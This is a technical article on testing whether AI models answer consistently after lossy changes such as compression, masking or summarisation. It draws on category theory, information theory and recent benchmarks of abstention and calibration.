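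The theorem assumes that there is a natural way to combine outputs computed separately for each arrow into one consistent output. For compact groups, this can be done by using each transformation's inverse to bring its output back, then averaging the results. Lossy changes have no inverses, so the assumption can fail. For example, if two objects are joined by one lossy arrow whose answer map S is linear, a suitable combination exists exactly when S can produce every possible output for the transformed input. The theorem would therefore not apply if those outputs included one for "not stated" that S never produces.

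*Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* (Maruyama, 2026) extends the theory to order-equivariant networks, which work on a finite partial order of sites. In a graph, for example, the sites are the vertices and edges, and each vertex ranks below the edges that touch it. The paper proves another universal approximation theorem. It also shows that if each site can exchange information only with its neighbours, an output after L rounds cannot depend on a site more than L steps away. If all information is labelled with the site it came from, the number of rounds needed for universality equals the largest distance between two sites. Ordinary message passing, which adds up neighbours' messages without such labels, isn't universal in general.

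The extension's equivariance comes from a group that rearranges the sites while preserving their order, so the extension adds no irreversible symmetries, despite its name. The order only helps determine which sites may communicate. For lossy changes, the earlier, more general theory remains the relevant one.

### The motion-sensing experiment

Maruyama (2025) combined a group with a partial order in *Learning with Category-Equivariant Representations for Human Activity Recognition*. The data were smartphone recordings of six activities, in windows of 128 readings from a three-axis accelerometer and a three-axis gyroscope. The group contains time shifts and changes in each sensor's gain (signal strength). The partial order goes from a sensor's three axes to their combined magnitude, √(x² + y² + z²), then to a total over both sensors. Taking the magnitude discards the direction of the motion.

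The features remove these influences one at a time. Dividing a sensor's readings by their overall size cancels the gain. Taking the magnitude cancels any rotation of the phone. A Fourier transform then splits the signal into waves. A time shift changes the position of each wave but not its strength, so keeping only the strengths of the 24 lowest frequencies cancels the shift. A linear classifier learns to predict the activity from these features.

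Maruyama trained the classifier on unaltered recordings and tested it on altered ones. The alterations shifted each test window by up to 18 readings, moving any pushed off one end to the other. They also multiplied each sensor's gain by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.4 and rotated its axes at random. Over five random draws, a classifier that used the raw time series averaged 17.7% accuracy, about the same as guessing among six activities. Features based on the group alone gave 44.1%, features based on the partial order alone gave 59.0%, and the combination gave 64.2%.

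The partial order seems to contribute more than the group, but the comparison doesn't fully separate their effects. The features that represent the partial order alone also use the Fourier step, so they too are insensitive to time shifts. The full set of features also includes each sensor's signal strength, which changes with the gain. The paper gives accuracy only on altered recordings, so the experiment shows that the method helps under these alterations but doesn't measure consistency. That would require the accuracy on the original recordings or a count of changed answers.

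A later experiment by Maruyama and Yasuda, which Maruyama describes in the 2026 paper, includes a clearly irreversible arrow. Five motion sensors sit on the torso, arms and legs, and the arrow merges the two arm sensors into one and the two leg sensors into one. A network designed around this structure reached 97.8% accuracy on three people who were not in the training data, compared with 63.3% for a transformer and 49.3% for a convolutional recurrent network. But those scores all come from the configuration with five separate sensors, so they don't show whether the answers stay consistent after the sensors merge.

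### Monads and coalgebras

Two other lines of work reach equivariance from opposite directions. Gavranović and colleagues start from pairs. For a group or monoid M and a set of inputs X, they form the set M × X of all pairs of a transformation and an input. The rule that turns X into M × X is an example of a monad, and a map that carries out the transformation in each pair,

M × X → X

is an algebra for that monad if it respects identities and composition. A structure-preserving map between two such algebras is exactly an equivariant map. Their aim goes beyond symmetry. The same language, applied to other constructions, describes lists, trees and recurrent networks, so a designer could state both the constraints on a network and its implementation in one theory.

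Mašulović (2026), in *Coalgebras for categorical deep learning*, turns the arrow around. A coalgebra sends each input to a table of all its transformed versions:

X → X^M

In the table of x, the entry for the transformation T is Tx. Structure-preserving maps between these coalgebras are again the equivariant maps, so the two approaches are equivalent for actions of groups and monoids. The first suits a test that applies one transformation at a time, and the second suits a dataset that stores each photo with all its altered copies. Other types of coalgebra also describe random and branching processes.

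Mašulović proved a universal approximation theorem for this setting, without experiments. The proof starts with an ordinary network f and corrects it using its outputs on all the transformed inputs. For a finite group G, the corrected network is

f̂(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹ f(gx)

This formula uses inverses, but the theorem only asks for some linear correction that always gives an equivariant result and leaves equivariant networks unchanged. Conversion to grey shows that such a correction can exist for a lossy transformation. Let T be the conversion, so TT = T, and let the answer map S be linear with SS = S. The corrected network is

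f̂(x) = f(x) − S f(x) + 2S f(Tx) − f(Tx)

Applying S to this formula gives S f(Tx), and so does replacing x by Tx, so f̂(Tx) = S f̂(x). If f was already equivariant, then f(Tx) = S f(x) and the formula returns f(x). If S leaves all answers unchanged, the formula reduces to f̂(x) = f(Tx), which means converting every picture to grey before giving it to the model.

### Pooling brain scans

Hospitals often have too few brain scans for a study, so researchers pool scans from several sites. The scanners differ, and so do the ages and other characteristics of the patients. In *Pooling Image Datasets with Multiple Covariate Shift and Imbalance*, Chytas, Lokhande and Singh (2024) treat scans as objects and differences in such characteristics as arrows. A network F turns each scan into a list of numbers, and a matrix W represents a step such as ten more years of age. Training reduces the sum of

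‖W F(s₁) − F(s₂)‖²

over pairs of scans s₁ and s₂ that differ by that step. This is the squared gap in a naturality square, with W as the answer map. Two steps correspond to applying W twice. For a change of scanner, W is the identity, because the scanner should make no difference.

On a large Alzheimer's dataset, this training made the network more consistent across scanners but had little effect on its accuracy. It cut a measure of the difference between scanners from 27 to 2, while the best earlier method cut it to 16. The network told patients from healthy people with 81% accuracy, against 80% without any correction. When it also had to respond correctly to five patient characteristics, the measure was 11 and the accuracy 80%.

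The two scans in a pair come from different people, since scanning one patient at both 60 and 70 would take ten years. The two people differ in more than age, so even an ideal network would leave a gap. A tester who compresses a photo or summarises a report avoids this problem, because both versions come from the same original.

### From definition to test protocol

These papers design architectures, prove what those architectures can represent and, in some cases, train them. None of them provides an evaluation suite for existing models. Maruyama's list of future work includes standardised suites that would test the group and the partial order separately. But the definition of naturality can be turned into a protocol for testing a model as a black box.

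The tester first chooses the objects, meaning the kinds of input and the question to ask about each. In the report example, these are R, E and G, with the question about the pump. The tester then chooses generating arrows that can be composed to produce all the others, which here are s and t. For each generating arrow, the tester writes an answer map and specifies the inputs to which it applies. For instance, a report that gives no date for the failure must either have its own answer or be excluded.

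The tester also needs a distance d between answers. For dates it could be the number of months between them, and for labels it could be 0 if they agree and 1 if they don't. The gap in the square for s at the report x is then

d(f_E(sx), S_s f_R(x))

The tester computes this gap for many reports and the corresponding gap for t on many summaries, then runs some composites directly and compares f_G(tsx) with S_t S_s f_R(x).

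### How gaps add up

Answer maps combine across kinds of input just as they do in a monoid. If every square for a generating arrow holds exactly, the squares for all composites therefore hold as well:

f_G(tsx) = S_t f_E(sx) = S_t S_s f_R(x)

Maruyama uses this argument to prove that the motion-sensing features are natural for every arrow after checking only the generators.

The first equality applies the square for t to sx, a summary that the program wrote. Checking translation only on summaries written by people therefore leaves out the case used in the proof.

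Real models satisfy the squares only approximately. Suppose the gap for s is at most ε_s and the gap for t at most ε_t, and suppose S_t stretches the distance between two answers by a factor of at most L. The triangle inequality then gives

d(f_G(tsx), S_t S_s f_R(x)) ≤ ε_t + L ε_s

The gap from the first arrow passes through the second answer map, which may enlarge or shrink it. After n steps with the same ε and L, the bound is

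ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

With ε = 0.02 and ten steps, the composite gap can reach 0.2 if L = 1. If L = 1.5, the bound is about 2.3, which is useless for answers that are probabilities. If L = 0.5, the gap stays below 0.04 however many steps there are. Lossy answer maps often shrink gaps because they merge answers. For example, dropping the day removes any disagreement between two dates in the same month.

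For labels that either agree or don't, no answer map can turn agreement into disagreement, so the composite's failure rate is at most the sum of the rates for its parts. If the square for s fails on 5% of reports and the square for t fails on 3% of the resulting summaries, the composite fails on at most 8%. The true figure may be lower, because failures can overlap or cancel. Suppose the model answers "14 March 2024" for the report, "April 2024" for the English summary and "März 2024" for the German one. Both generating squares fail but the composite square holds, so testing only the whole pipeline would miss both failures.

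Checking every composite is rarely possible. Five transformations that can follow one another freely give 125 sequences of length three and almost ten million of length ten. A reasonable choice is to measure every generator and then sample the sequences that users are likely to produce, such as cropping, then recompressing, then covering a name.

A small gap inside a network can also limit how much its performance drops. Maruyama proves that a group of perturbations changes the average loss by at most a constant times the average distance they move the internal features. The constant measures how sensitive the classifier and the loss are to changes in those features. The bound requires a loss that varies smoothly with the features, so it doesn't directly limit how many final labels change.

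### Random transformations

A probability kernel describes a random transformation, such as a summariser that samples its words. It is a rule that gives each input x a probability T(y|x) for every possible output y. A fixed program is the special case in which one output has probability 1. Two kernels combine by summing over everything that could happen in between:

(UT)(z|x) = Σ_y U(z|y) T(y|x)

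With this rule, sets and kernels form a category. Categories with random arrows have a large literature, which the survey thesis *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (Crescenzi, 2024) leaves out.

The model may sample its answers too, and the answer map may be random. A common measure of the gap between the two resulting answer distributions is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. No kernel can increase this distance, so L is at most 1 and the total gap is at most the sum of the individual gaps. The tester has to estimate the distributions from repeated runs. With 100 runs, the standard error of an answer's observed share can be as large as five percentage points.

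A model can get every answer about a summary wrong and still produce the correct distribution of answers. Suppose the summariser mentions the month of the pump failure in half of its runs, so the correct answer is "March 2024" half the time and "not stated" otherwise. Suppose also that the model answers "not stated" whenever the summary gives the month, and guesses "March 2024" whenever it doesn't. It still gives each answer half the time, so the gap is zero.

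The solution is to keep each sampled summary and judge the model's answer to that particular text. This treats the random transformation as a collection of fixed ones, one for each random draw, and each can have its own answer map. The tester then has to know what information each summary kept.

### Do the answer maps do all the work?

Naturality compares the model with answer maps that the tester supplies. If those maps are wrong, the test is wrong, and category theory doesn't determine how a summary should change an answer. A critic could fairly conclude that the difficult part is choosing the maps, which the tester must do before applying any of the mathematics.

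Every consistency test relies on answer maps, even if no one writes them down. A test suite that only counts changed answers uses the map that leaves every answer unchanged, for every transformation and every question. Setting up the two functors requires the tester to state and justify that choice.

The maps must also compose, so the map for ts must equal S_t S_s. Suppose a tester expects only the month from the English summary but the exact day from the German one. Reports of failures on 14 March and 15 March both give the answer "March 2024" in English, and no map S_t can turn that one answer into two different days. These expectations are inconsistent, and a tester can discover this before running any model. Maruyama similarly argues that constraints in network design must compose because arrows do, which distinguishes a categorical design from an ad hoc list of shared weights.

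Compatible maps can still be wrong. For example, maps that leave every answer unchanged are always compatible, but requiring them for every mask forces a model to give the same answer whatever the input. Checking compatibility therefore exposes contradictions within a test suite, but the tester still has to work out what the correct answer to each question becomes after each transformation.

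## What is the right answer once information has been lost?

When an input has lost information, the right answer is often a probability. A predictor that can no longer tell what the original input was should average its predictions over all the inputs that could have been the original. This rule shows when a model should keep or change its answer after a lossy transformation.

### The averaging rule

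Let X be a random input and Y the correct answer to a fixed question about it. Even a perfect predictor may be unable to determine Y from X, because an input such as a photo rarely contains enough information to answer every question about a scene. Let p(y|x) be the probability that a perfect predictor assigns to the answer y given the whole input x.

Now suppose the predictor sees only z = Tx, where T follows a fixed rule. By the law of total expectation, an overall average equals the average of the group averages, weighted by the size of each group. If we group the cases that lead to z by their original input, this gives

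P(y | z) = Σ_x P(y | x, z) P(x | z)

Anyone who knows x can work out z, so z adds nothing, and P(y | x, z) is just p(y|x). Inputs that T doesn't turn into z have P(x | z) = 0 and drop out of the sum. This leaves

P(y | z) = Σ_{x: Tx = z} P(x | z) p(y|x)

The ideal predictor therefore averages its full-information probabilities over all inputs that T turns into z, weighting each input by its probability given z. If T is random, the average includes every input that could have produced z, and the formula still holds as long as the randomness adds no information about the answer beyond what x contains.

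*Explaining by Removing* (2020), a paper on explaining a model's output by hiding parts of its input, proves that this average is the only way to predict from partial inputs without violating the laws of probability. The proof takes as given the model's predictions for complete inputs and a distribution of inputs. Filling a hidden part with a default value is correct only if that part always has that value. A model makes this error when it treats a grey mask as a grey object. The average can still be a bad prediction if the predictions it combines are bad.

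### An answer that should change

Suppose two photos show the same carton of milk, and the question is whether the milk is still good. In photo A the printed date is next week, and the ideal predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. In photo B the date was a few days ago, and the probability is 0.3. Heavy compression makes the date illegible and turns both photos into the same file. If the two photos are equally likely, the right report for that file is

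0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

If the predictor must choose between "yes" and "no", its best answer is "yes" for photo A, "no" for photo B and "yes" for the compressed file. The answer for photo B therefore flips, so the ideal predictor has a flip rate of 50% on this pair.

A model that avoided the flip would be less accurate on the originals and no more accurate after compression. Both photos become the same file, so a model that never flips must give the same answer for both originals. Always answering "yes" is right 60% of the time on the originals, while the ideal predictor is right 80% of the time, the average of 90% and 70%. On the compressed file, both are right 60% of the time.

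As with the two cat photos, no single answer map gives the right result for every input, because the right answer for Tx depends on which other inputs T merges with x. If a third photo showed the date in print large enough to survive compression, its probability should stay at 0.9, while photo A's should fall to 0.6.

The right probability also depends on how common those inputs are. If photos like A were three times as common as photos like B, it would be 0.75. Testers rarely know such frequencies, which is the rule's main practical weakness. Without them, a tester still knows that the right probability lies between the lowest and highest values among the merged inputs, here 0.3 and 0.9.

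The rule also implies that compression leaves the ideal predictor's average report unchanged. In the example, the average is 0.6 before and after. If a model's average probability of "yes" over a large, representative set of photos rises sharply after compression, its probabilities must be wrong before compression, after it, or both. A tester can detect this without knowing the right answers.

### Sufficiency

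Invariance is the right demand when the inputs that T merges all call for the same answer. Information theory makes this precise. The entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty about Y in bits: a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between Y and X is the amount by which seeing X reduces this uncertainty on average:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

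According to the data-processing inequality, no processing of X, fixed or random, can increase the information it holds about Y:

I(Y; TX) ≤ I(Y; X)

This also applies to software that sharpens or enlarges a compressed photo. The software may make the picture easier to read, but it can't bring back evidence the file no longer contains.

In the milk example, the uncertainty about the answer is 0.971 bits before anyone sees a photo and 0.675 bits on average afterwards, so the photo provides 0.296 bits. The compressed file provides none, because it is the same in both cases.

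The transformed input is sufficient for a question if the two sides of the inequality are equal. This happens exactly when p(y|x) is the same for all the inputs that T merges (ignoring inputs that never occur). The ideal predictor then gives Tx the same probabilities as x, because it averages p(y|x) over the merged inputs. If p(y|x) differs among the merged inputs, the average must differ from p(y|x) for at least one of them, so it would be wrong to require the same probabilities for Tx and x.

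The same file can be sufficient for one question and not for another. The compressed milk photo is no longer sufficient for reading the date, but it may be sufficient for telling whether the picture contains a carton. The best yes-or-no answer can also stay the same when the file is not sufficient. If the probability of "yes" were 0.9 for one photo and 0.7 for the other, the average would be 0.8, and the best answer would be "yes" in all three cases even though the file had lost information. A test can therefore require invariance in more cases if it compares only final answers than if it compares probabilities.

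Sufficiency depends on what an ideal predictor could extract from the input, and a real model may extract much less. An ideal Gaussian blur is sufficient for every question because it can be inverted, however badly a model performs on blurred images. If the transformed input is sufficient and a model no longer gives the correct answer it gave before, the model is at fault. Testers often use what people can still recognise as a proxy for sufficiency.

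### Compression that keeps what a set of tasks needs

A tester may want a transformed input to be sufficient for many questions at once. In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) worked out how small a file can be if it must serve a set of prediction tasks, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

They replaced groups with equivalence relations, which sort inputs into classes. Every input is equivalent to itself. If x is equivalent to x′, then x′ is equivalent to x. If x is equivalent to x′ and x′ to x″, then x is equivalent to x″. The definition doesn't require a transformation from one input to another, or one that reverses it. Any lossy transformation that follows a fixed rule defines such a relation, in which two inputs are equivalent if the transformation gives the same result for both.

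A task is invariant if p(y|x) is the same for every input x in a class of equivalent inputs. A maximal invariant M is a function that gives two inputs the same value exactly when they are equivalent, so its value identifies the class. For example, if two points in a plane are equivalent when a rotation around the centre takes one to the other, distance from the centre is a maximal invariant. Dubois and colleagues proved that predicting M is the hardest invariant task, so a file that is good enough for predicting M is good enough for every other invariant task.

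They measured performance by the log loss, which penalises a predictor by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Suppose we accept an increase of at most δ bits in the lowest achievable loss on any invariant task. The smallest possible average file size is then

Rate(δ) = H[M(X)] − δ

or zero if δ is larger than H[M(X)]. To lose nothing, the file needs H[M(X)] bits. For example, recording 1,000 fair coin tosses in order takes 1,000 bits. For tasks in which the order doesn't matter, the number of heads is a maximal invariant, and recording it takes only about 6 bits on average.

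The tester's choice of which inputs count as equivalent determines which questions can still be answered from the file. If total occlusion counts as a harmless change, all images are equivalent, so M is constant and the required file size is zero. The only invariant tasks left are those whose answers don't depend on the image.

Dubois and colleagues studied less extreme cases using handwritten digits. They trained compressors with three sets of transformations, which all preserved the digit but discarded progressively more of everything else. The compressed files took 185.3, 79.0 and 5.7 bits. Distinguishing ten equally common digits takes about 3.3 bits, so the smallest files had little room for anything else, such as the slant of the handwriting.

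For photographs, they built a compressor on CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, which in effect treats an image and its caption as equivalent. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, the compressed files averaged about 1,350 bits each, less than a thousandth the size of the JPEGs. A classifier using these files reached 76.3% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for a strong model trained on the uncompressed images. On images of tissue samples, its accuracy was slightly lower than the comparison model's, at 80.9% against 82.6%.

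The team also tested sufficiency directly by looking for images that had different labels but the same compressed file, and concluded that compression had lost nothing these tasks needed. This check is weak for files of that size. With 2¹³⁵⁰ possible files, even a compressor that assigned them at random would almost never give two images the same one.

Dubois and colleagues warn that the lost information becomes a problem if the tasks change later. A file that keeps roughly what a caption would say may not have enough detail to trace the outlines of the objects in the picture. They suggest keeping an original copy as one solution.

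### How long does a summary have to be?

Compaction raises the same problem for AI agents. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on agents with very long working histories, points out that two different histories can have the same summary. If a later question depends on the difference between them, a model can't recover the answer from the summary alone. The summariser has to decide what to keep before anyone knows the question.

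An agent could store its full history and write a new summary for every question, but this is slow and expensive. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues estimate in *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) that condensing 800,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 costs $13 and takes more than 26 minutes. Most agents therefore continue from a single summary.

Finding the minimum length of that summary is a communication problem. Suppose Alice has some data and Bob has a question about it that Alice doesn't know. She sends Bob one message, and he has to answer from that message alone. The one-way communication complexity of the problem is the length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's error rate below a chosen limit. Tirmazi and colleagues proved that the smallest adequate summary has exactly this length. The summariser corresponds to Alice and the model that later reads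 the summary corresponds to Bob, so any method for one problem also works for the other.

This lets agent designers use existing results from communication theory. For example, an agent might list the software packages that a project uses, and a user might later ask whether any of them appears on a list of vulnerable packages. The user's list could contain just one package, which could be any package in existence. To answer every such question correctly from the summary, the agent must be able to recover the project's complete list from it. When the project uses only a tiny fraction of all possible packages, the summary can't be much shorter than a copy of that list.

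Some compaction tools write new text, while others only select parts of the old. The coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI have a model write a summary, whereas the message trimmer in LangChain, a software library for building agents, only deletes messages. Tirmazi and colleagues showed that selecting can require much more space. Suppose a history contains some of n possible items, each of which takes log₂ n bits to write down, and the task is to determine which ones it contains. A rewritten summary can use one bit per possible item to mark it as present or absent, which takes n bits. A tool that only selects items needs n log₂ n bits if it must never be wrong. With 1,024 possible items, that is 10,240 bits instead of 1,024.

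The proof is a counting argument. The tool must keep a different selection for each of the 2ⁿ possible histories, because otherwise the reader couldn't tell them apart. Only 2ⁿ selections are possible, so the tool has to use every one of them, including the one with all n items. Only the history with all n items allows that selection, so the tool must keep everything in that history.

These results concern only information, so a short enough summary may exist in theory even if no language model can write or use it. The theorem also assumes that the questions don't depend on the summary's wording, and it covers only a single compaction. Further compactions can't recover lost information, because of the data-processing inequality.

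Tirmazi and colleagues used the theorem to evaluate Anthropic's commercial compaction service running Claude Opus 4.8. They gave the model a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens long, and told it that all later questions would ask whether a particular address was on the list. The best possible summary for this task is known approximately, and a data structure called a Bloom filter comes close to it. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. For each item on the list, fixed formulas pick a few positions, and the filter sets the bits there to 1. To look up an item, one checks the bits at its positions. If any is still 0, the item is certainly not on the list, and if all are 1, it probably is.

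The service produced summaries of about 14,000 bits, or roughly 1,800 characters. The model then answered 200 questions, half of them about addresses on the list. In three runs it got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of them wrong, no better than guessing. A Bloom filter of the same size would get about a third wrong, and the theoretical minimum is about a quarter. When the model could still see the full list, it got only 2% wrong, so the compaction caused the failure. The summaries described the kinds of address on the list, such as phishing pages and sites about Montreal, which hardly helps to distinguish a listed phishing page from an unlisted one.

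The experiment tested one service with one unusual kind of question, and the team doesn't claim that other services or prompts would do as badly. Using a Bloom filter would also require the model to apply the filter's formulas reliably, which may be unrealistic without an external tool. Still, the experiment illustrates the averaging rule. If the summary holds no information about whether an address was on the list, and half of the questions concern listed addresses, the right report is 50%, and a confident "yes" or "no" is unjustified even when it happens to be correct.

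### Keep the answer, make it less specific, or abstain

Most users want an answer rather than a probability. A tester can require a model to keep its original answer, give a less specific one, or abstain. Which is right depends on how likely the original answer still is to be correct and how harmful a mistake would be.

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs c points, and abstaining earns nothing. An answer that is right with probability p earns p − c(1 − p) points on average. This is more than zero when

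p > c/(1 + c)

If c = 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the model should answer "yes" for the compressed milk photo. If c = 2, the threshold is about 0.67. The model should still answer "yes" for photo A, which is right with probability 0.9, and "no" for photo B, which is right with probability 0.7, but it should abstain on the compressed file. In this case, a tester who requires either original answer after compression is requiring the wrong response.

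A less specific answer often avoids this choice. The probability of a broad answer is the sum of the probabilities of the specific answers it covers, so it is never lower than any of them. For a blurred photo, the probabilities might be 0.5 for a golden retriever, 0.4 for a Labrador and 0.1 for a cat. If the model answers only when the probability is at least 0.8, it can't name the breed, but it can answer "dog", which has a probability of 0.9.

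Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, applied this idea to long texts. Their method has a model split its text into single claims and rate its confidence in each. For every doubtful claim, the model writes a series of increasingly vague versions, ending with no claim at all. The method then keeps the most specific version that passes a confidence threshold. Goren and colleagues measured the error rate at each level of retained information, and by this measure their method did up to 35.61% better than deleting doubtful claims. They studied gaps in a model's knowledge rather than damaged inputs, but in both cases the model must choose how specific to be. If a summary has dropped the day of a pump failure but kept the month, the right answer is "March 2024" rather than "14 March 2024" or "I don't know".

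Sometimes only part of the answer is missing. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) tests models on blurred or partly covered documents, such as a prescription where the unit of the dose is legible but the frequency isn't. The model should report what it can read and say which parts are uncertain.

A model that always abstains never gives a wrong answer, so a test that demands abstention must also count abstentions on inputs that contain enough information to answer. A model can also be right to answer when the direct evidence is gone. If a mask covers the stove in a kitchen photo, the rest of the room may still make a kettle likely, and the averaging rule requires the model to use that context. But it would be wrong to describe the kettle as though it were visible.

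### Do models abstain when they should?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models rarely abstain unless they are prompted or trained to do so. The most extreme test removes the image completely. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images without supplying them. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions typical of benchmarks raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Four leading models also kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks without seeing any images. Much of the evidence for the right answers must therefore be in the questions themselves, so a correct answer doesn't prove that a model used the image. Stronger models released since then may behave differently.

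When only part of the image is missing, it is harder to say whether a model should abstain. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) added the option "unknown" to yes-or-no questions and tested seven open models. With 75% of the image blacked out, no model chose "unknown" more than 9% of the time. But answering was often reasonable, because without that option the models were still right on 76–81% of the questions in POPE, a benchmark about which objects a picture contains.

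When images consisted of 75% random noise, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 78% and 81% of the time, while the other five models did so at most 16% of the time. These two models also had the lowest POPE accuracy under noise, at 54% and 60%, where guessing gives about 50%, so their abstentions look appropriate. But when there was no image at all, neither model ever chose "unknown", even though their accuracy was also close to guessing.

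A model's probabilities can change when evidence is lost, even if its answer doesn't, so a test that records only final answers can miss the effect. When Lan and colleagues blacked out the object in question along its exact outline, the models still answered "yes" for 67–94% of the POPE images, but their preference for "yes" over "no" weakened. The averaging rule requires a shift in this direction, because the silhouette and the surroundings still suggest what the object was.

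A model's verbally stated confidence may not respond at all when its input loses information. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two small models on photos of food with four possible answers each. One of them, Qwen2-VL-2B, was still 95% accurate after JPEG compression at quality 7, so the compressed photos kept nearly all the information the task needed. Severe darkening with added noise reduced its accuracy from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all conditions, although by the averaging rule it should have fallen with the accuracy.

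Ferdous also measured the probabilities the model gave to the words in its answers. In most conditions these distinguished right answers from wrong ones well, but under severe darkening they were little better than chance. Each condition had only about 100 photos, so the individual figures are uncertain. The overconfidence isn't limited to small models. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do not Know*, found it in most of their experiments with three leading commercial models, whose estimates of their own uncertainty got worse as the images became more damaged.

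Some models can recognise that evidence is missing but answer anyway. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) paired unedited photos with questions, some of which couldn't be answered from the photo. When asked the unanswerable questions directly, eight open models abstained on 11.4% of them and three closed models on 16.3%. When asked instead whether the photo contained enough evidence, the open models correctly said "no" for 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and the closed models for 94.9%. But the closed models also said "no" for 31.6% of the answerable questions. Asking a model to check for missing evidence therefore prevents many unjustified answers but also causes needless abstentions.

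Text models have similar difficulties. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets, some of which contained mathematics and science problems made unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) altered reference documents so that they no longer properly supported an answer. When a question involved several documents, even leading models recognised when to refuse in fewer than half of cases. Both overconfidence and excessive caution were common.

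Training may explain much of this behaviour. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, proved that a model that ignores images can come within

I(A; V | Q)

of the lowest possible training loss. This is the information that the image V provides about the answer A beyond what the question Q already reveals. If questions often give their answers away, a model loses little by not looking. Ordinary training data also contain no missing images, so nothing teaches the model to decline.

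Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model without an image behaves as if it averaged over the images that the question makes likely, which would be the averaging rule. They then replace the average with the answer for the single most likely image, which is accurate only if one kind of image dominates. If photos like A are three times as common as photos like B, a model that answers as if it saw photo A reports 0.9 for the milk when it should report 0.75.

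Training can teach models to decline to answer. Ahmed and colleagues showed ten models the same questions with the correct image, a blank image and two kinds of wrong image, and trained them to answer only when the image was correct. The share of responses that treated a blank or wrong image as real evidence fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. However, the models sometimes declined even when the image was correct, at rates between 3.5% and 25% across four training runs of one model. The training used only images that were completely blank or wrong, so the results don't show whether these models would decline at the right point as an image gradually loses detail.

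## How can a tester tell whether the right answer survived the change?

A consistency test can report a fault where there is none, because the transformation may have removed or changed the answer. Such false alarms are common. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4 and two other language models, using 36 metamorphic relations for text. On average, 18% of the tests found a violation. Of the 937 violations the team checked by hand, only about 60% were real faults. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which describes the same experiment, explains why false alarms are hard to avoid. A misspelling or a paraphrase can change the input's meaning, two different outputs can both be acceptable, and the software that compares outputs can be wrong about whether they mean the same thing.

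Cho and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as an implication between a relation on inputs and a relation on outputs:

R_in(x, x′) ⇒ R_out(f(x), f(x′))

If x′ is supposed to be a paraphrase of x but isn't, the implication doesn't constrain the outputs, so a changed answer is not a violation. The tester therefore has to show separately that the input relation holds. For a lossy transformation, this means showing that Tx still contains enough information to answer the question.

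### People as the standard

For images, a tester can find out how much damage people tolerate before their decisions change. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a change to an image that doesn't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect a vision system's either.

To apply this rule, they needed a common scale for damage. The settings of a transformation don't provide one, since the same brightening can rescue a dark photo and ruin a bright one. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), which takes the information that a simple mathematical model of human vision gets from the changed image and divides it by what the same model gets from the original. Visual change is then

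Δ(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′)

with two exceptions. It is 0 if a second measure, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, indicates that people can't see the change at all. It is also 0 if VIF is above 1, which means that the change improved the picture. The scale suits blur, noise, brightness and colour changes, but not geometric changes such as rotation.

About 2,000 people did the experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant chose between "car" and "not car". The team tested eight transformations, with 1,000 pairs of original and transformed images for each, and five people judged every image. The team then sorted the pairs by how much the image had visually changed and used a statistical test to find the point where people's performance fell significantly below its starting level. Changes up to that point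 make up the human-tolerated range.

The range has two versions, because performance can mean accuracy or agreement with the answer given for the original. Each leads to a requirement for the vision system:

- **Correctness-preservation:** on images with Δ ≤ t_c, the system must be at least as accurate as on the originals.
- **Prediction-preservation:** on images with Δ ≤ t_p, the system must keep its original answer at least as often as it does on barely changed images.

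The second requirement needs no correct labels for the test images. It uses barely changed images as the baseline because comparing the originals with themselves would always give 100% agreement.

The thresholds for photos from ImageNet were:

| Transformation | t_c (accuracy) | t_p (same answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
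| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift of colour channels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For example, a system should recognise cars as accurately as before when artificial frost causes a visual change of up to 0.84, and it should keep its answers up to 0.91. (For brightness, the paper's worked example gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead of the values in its table.)

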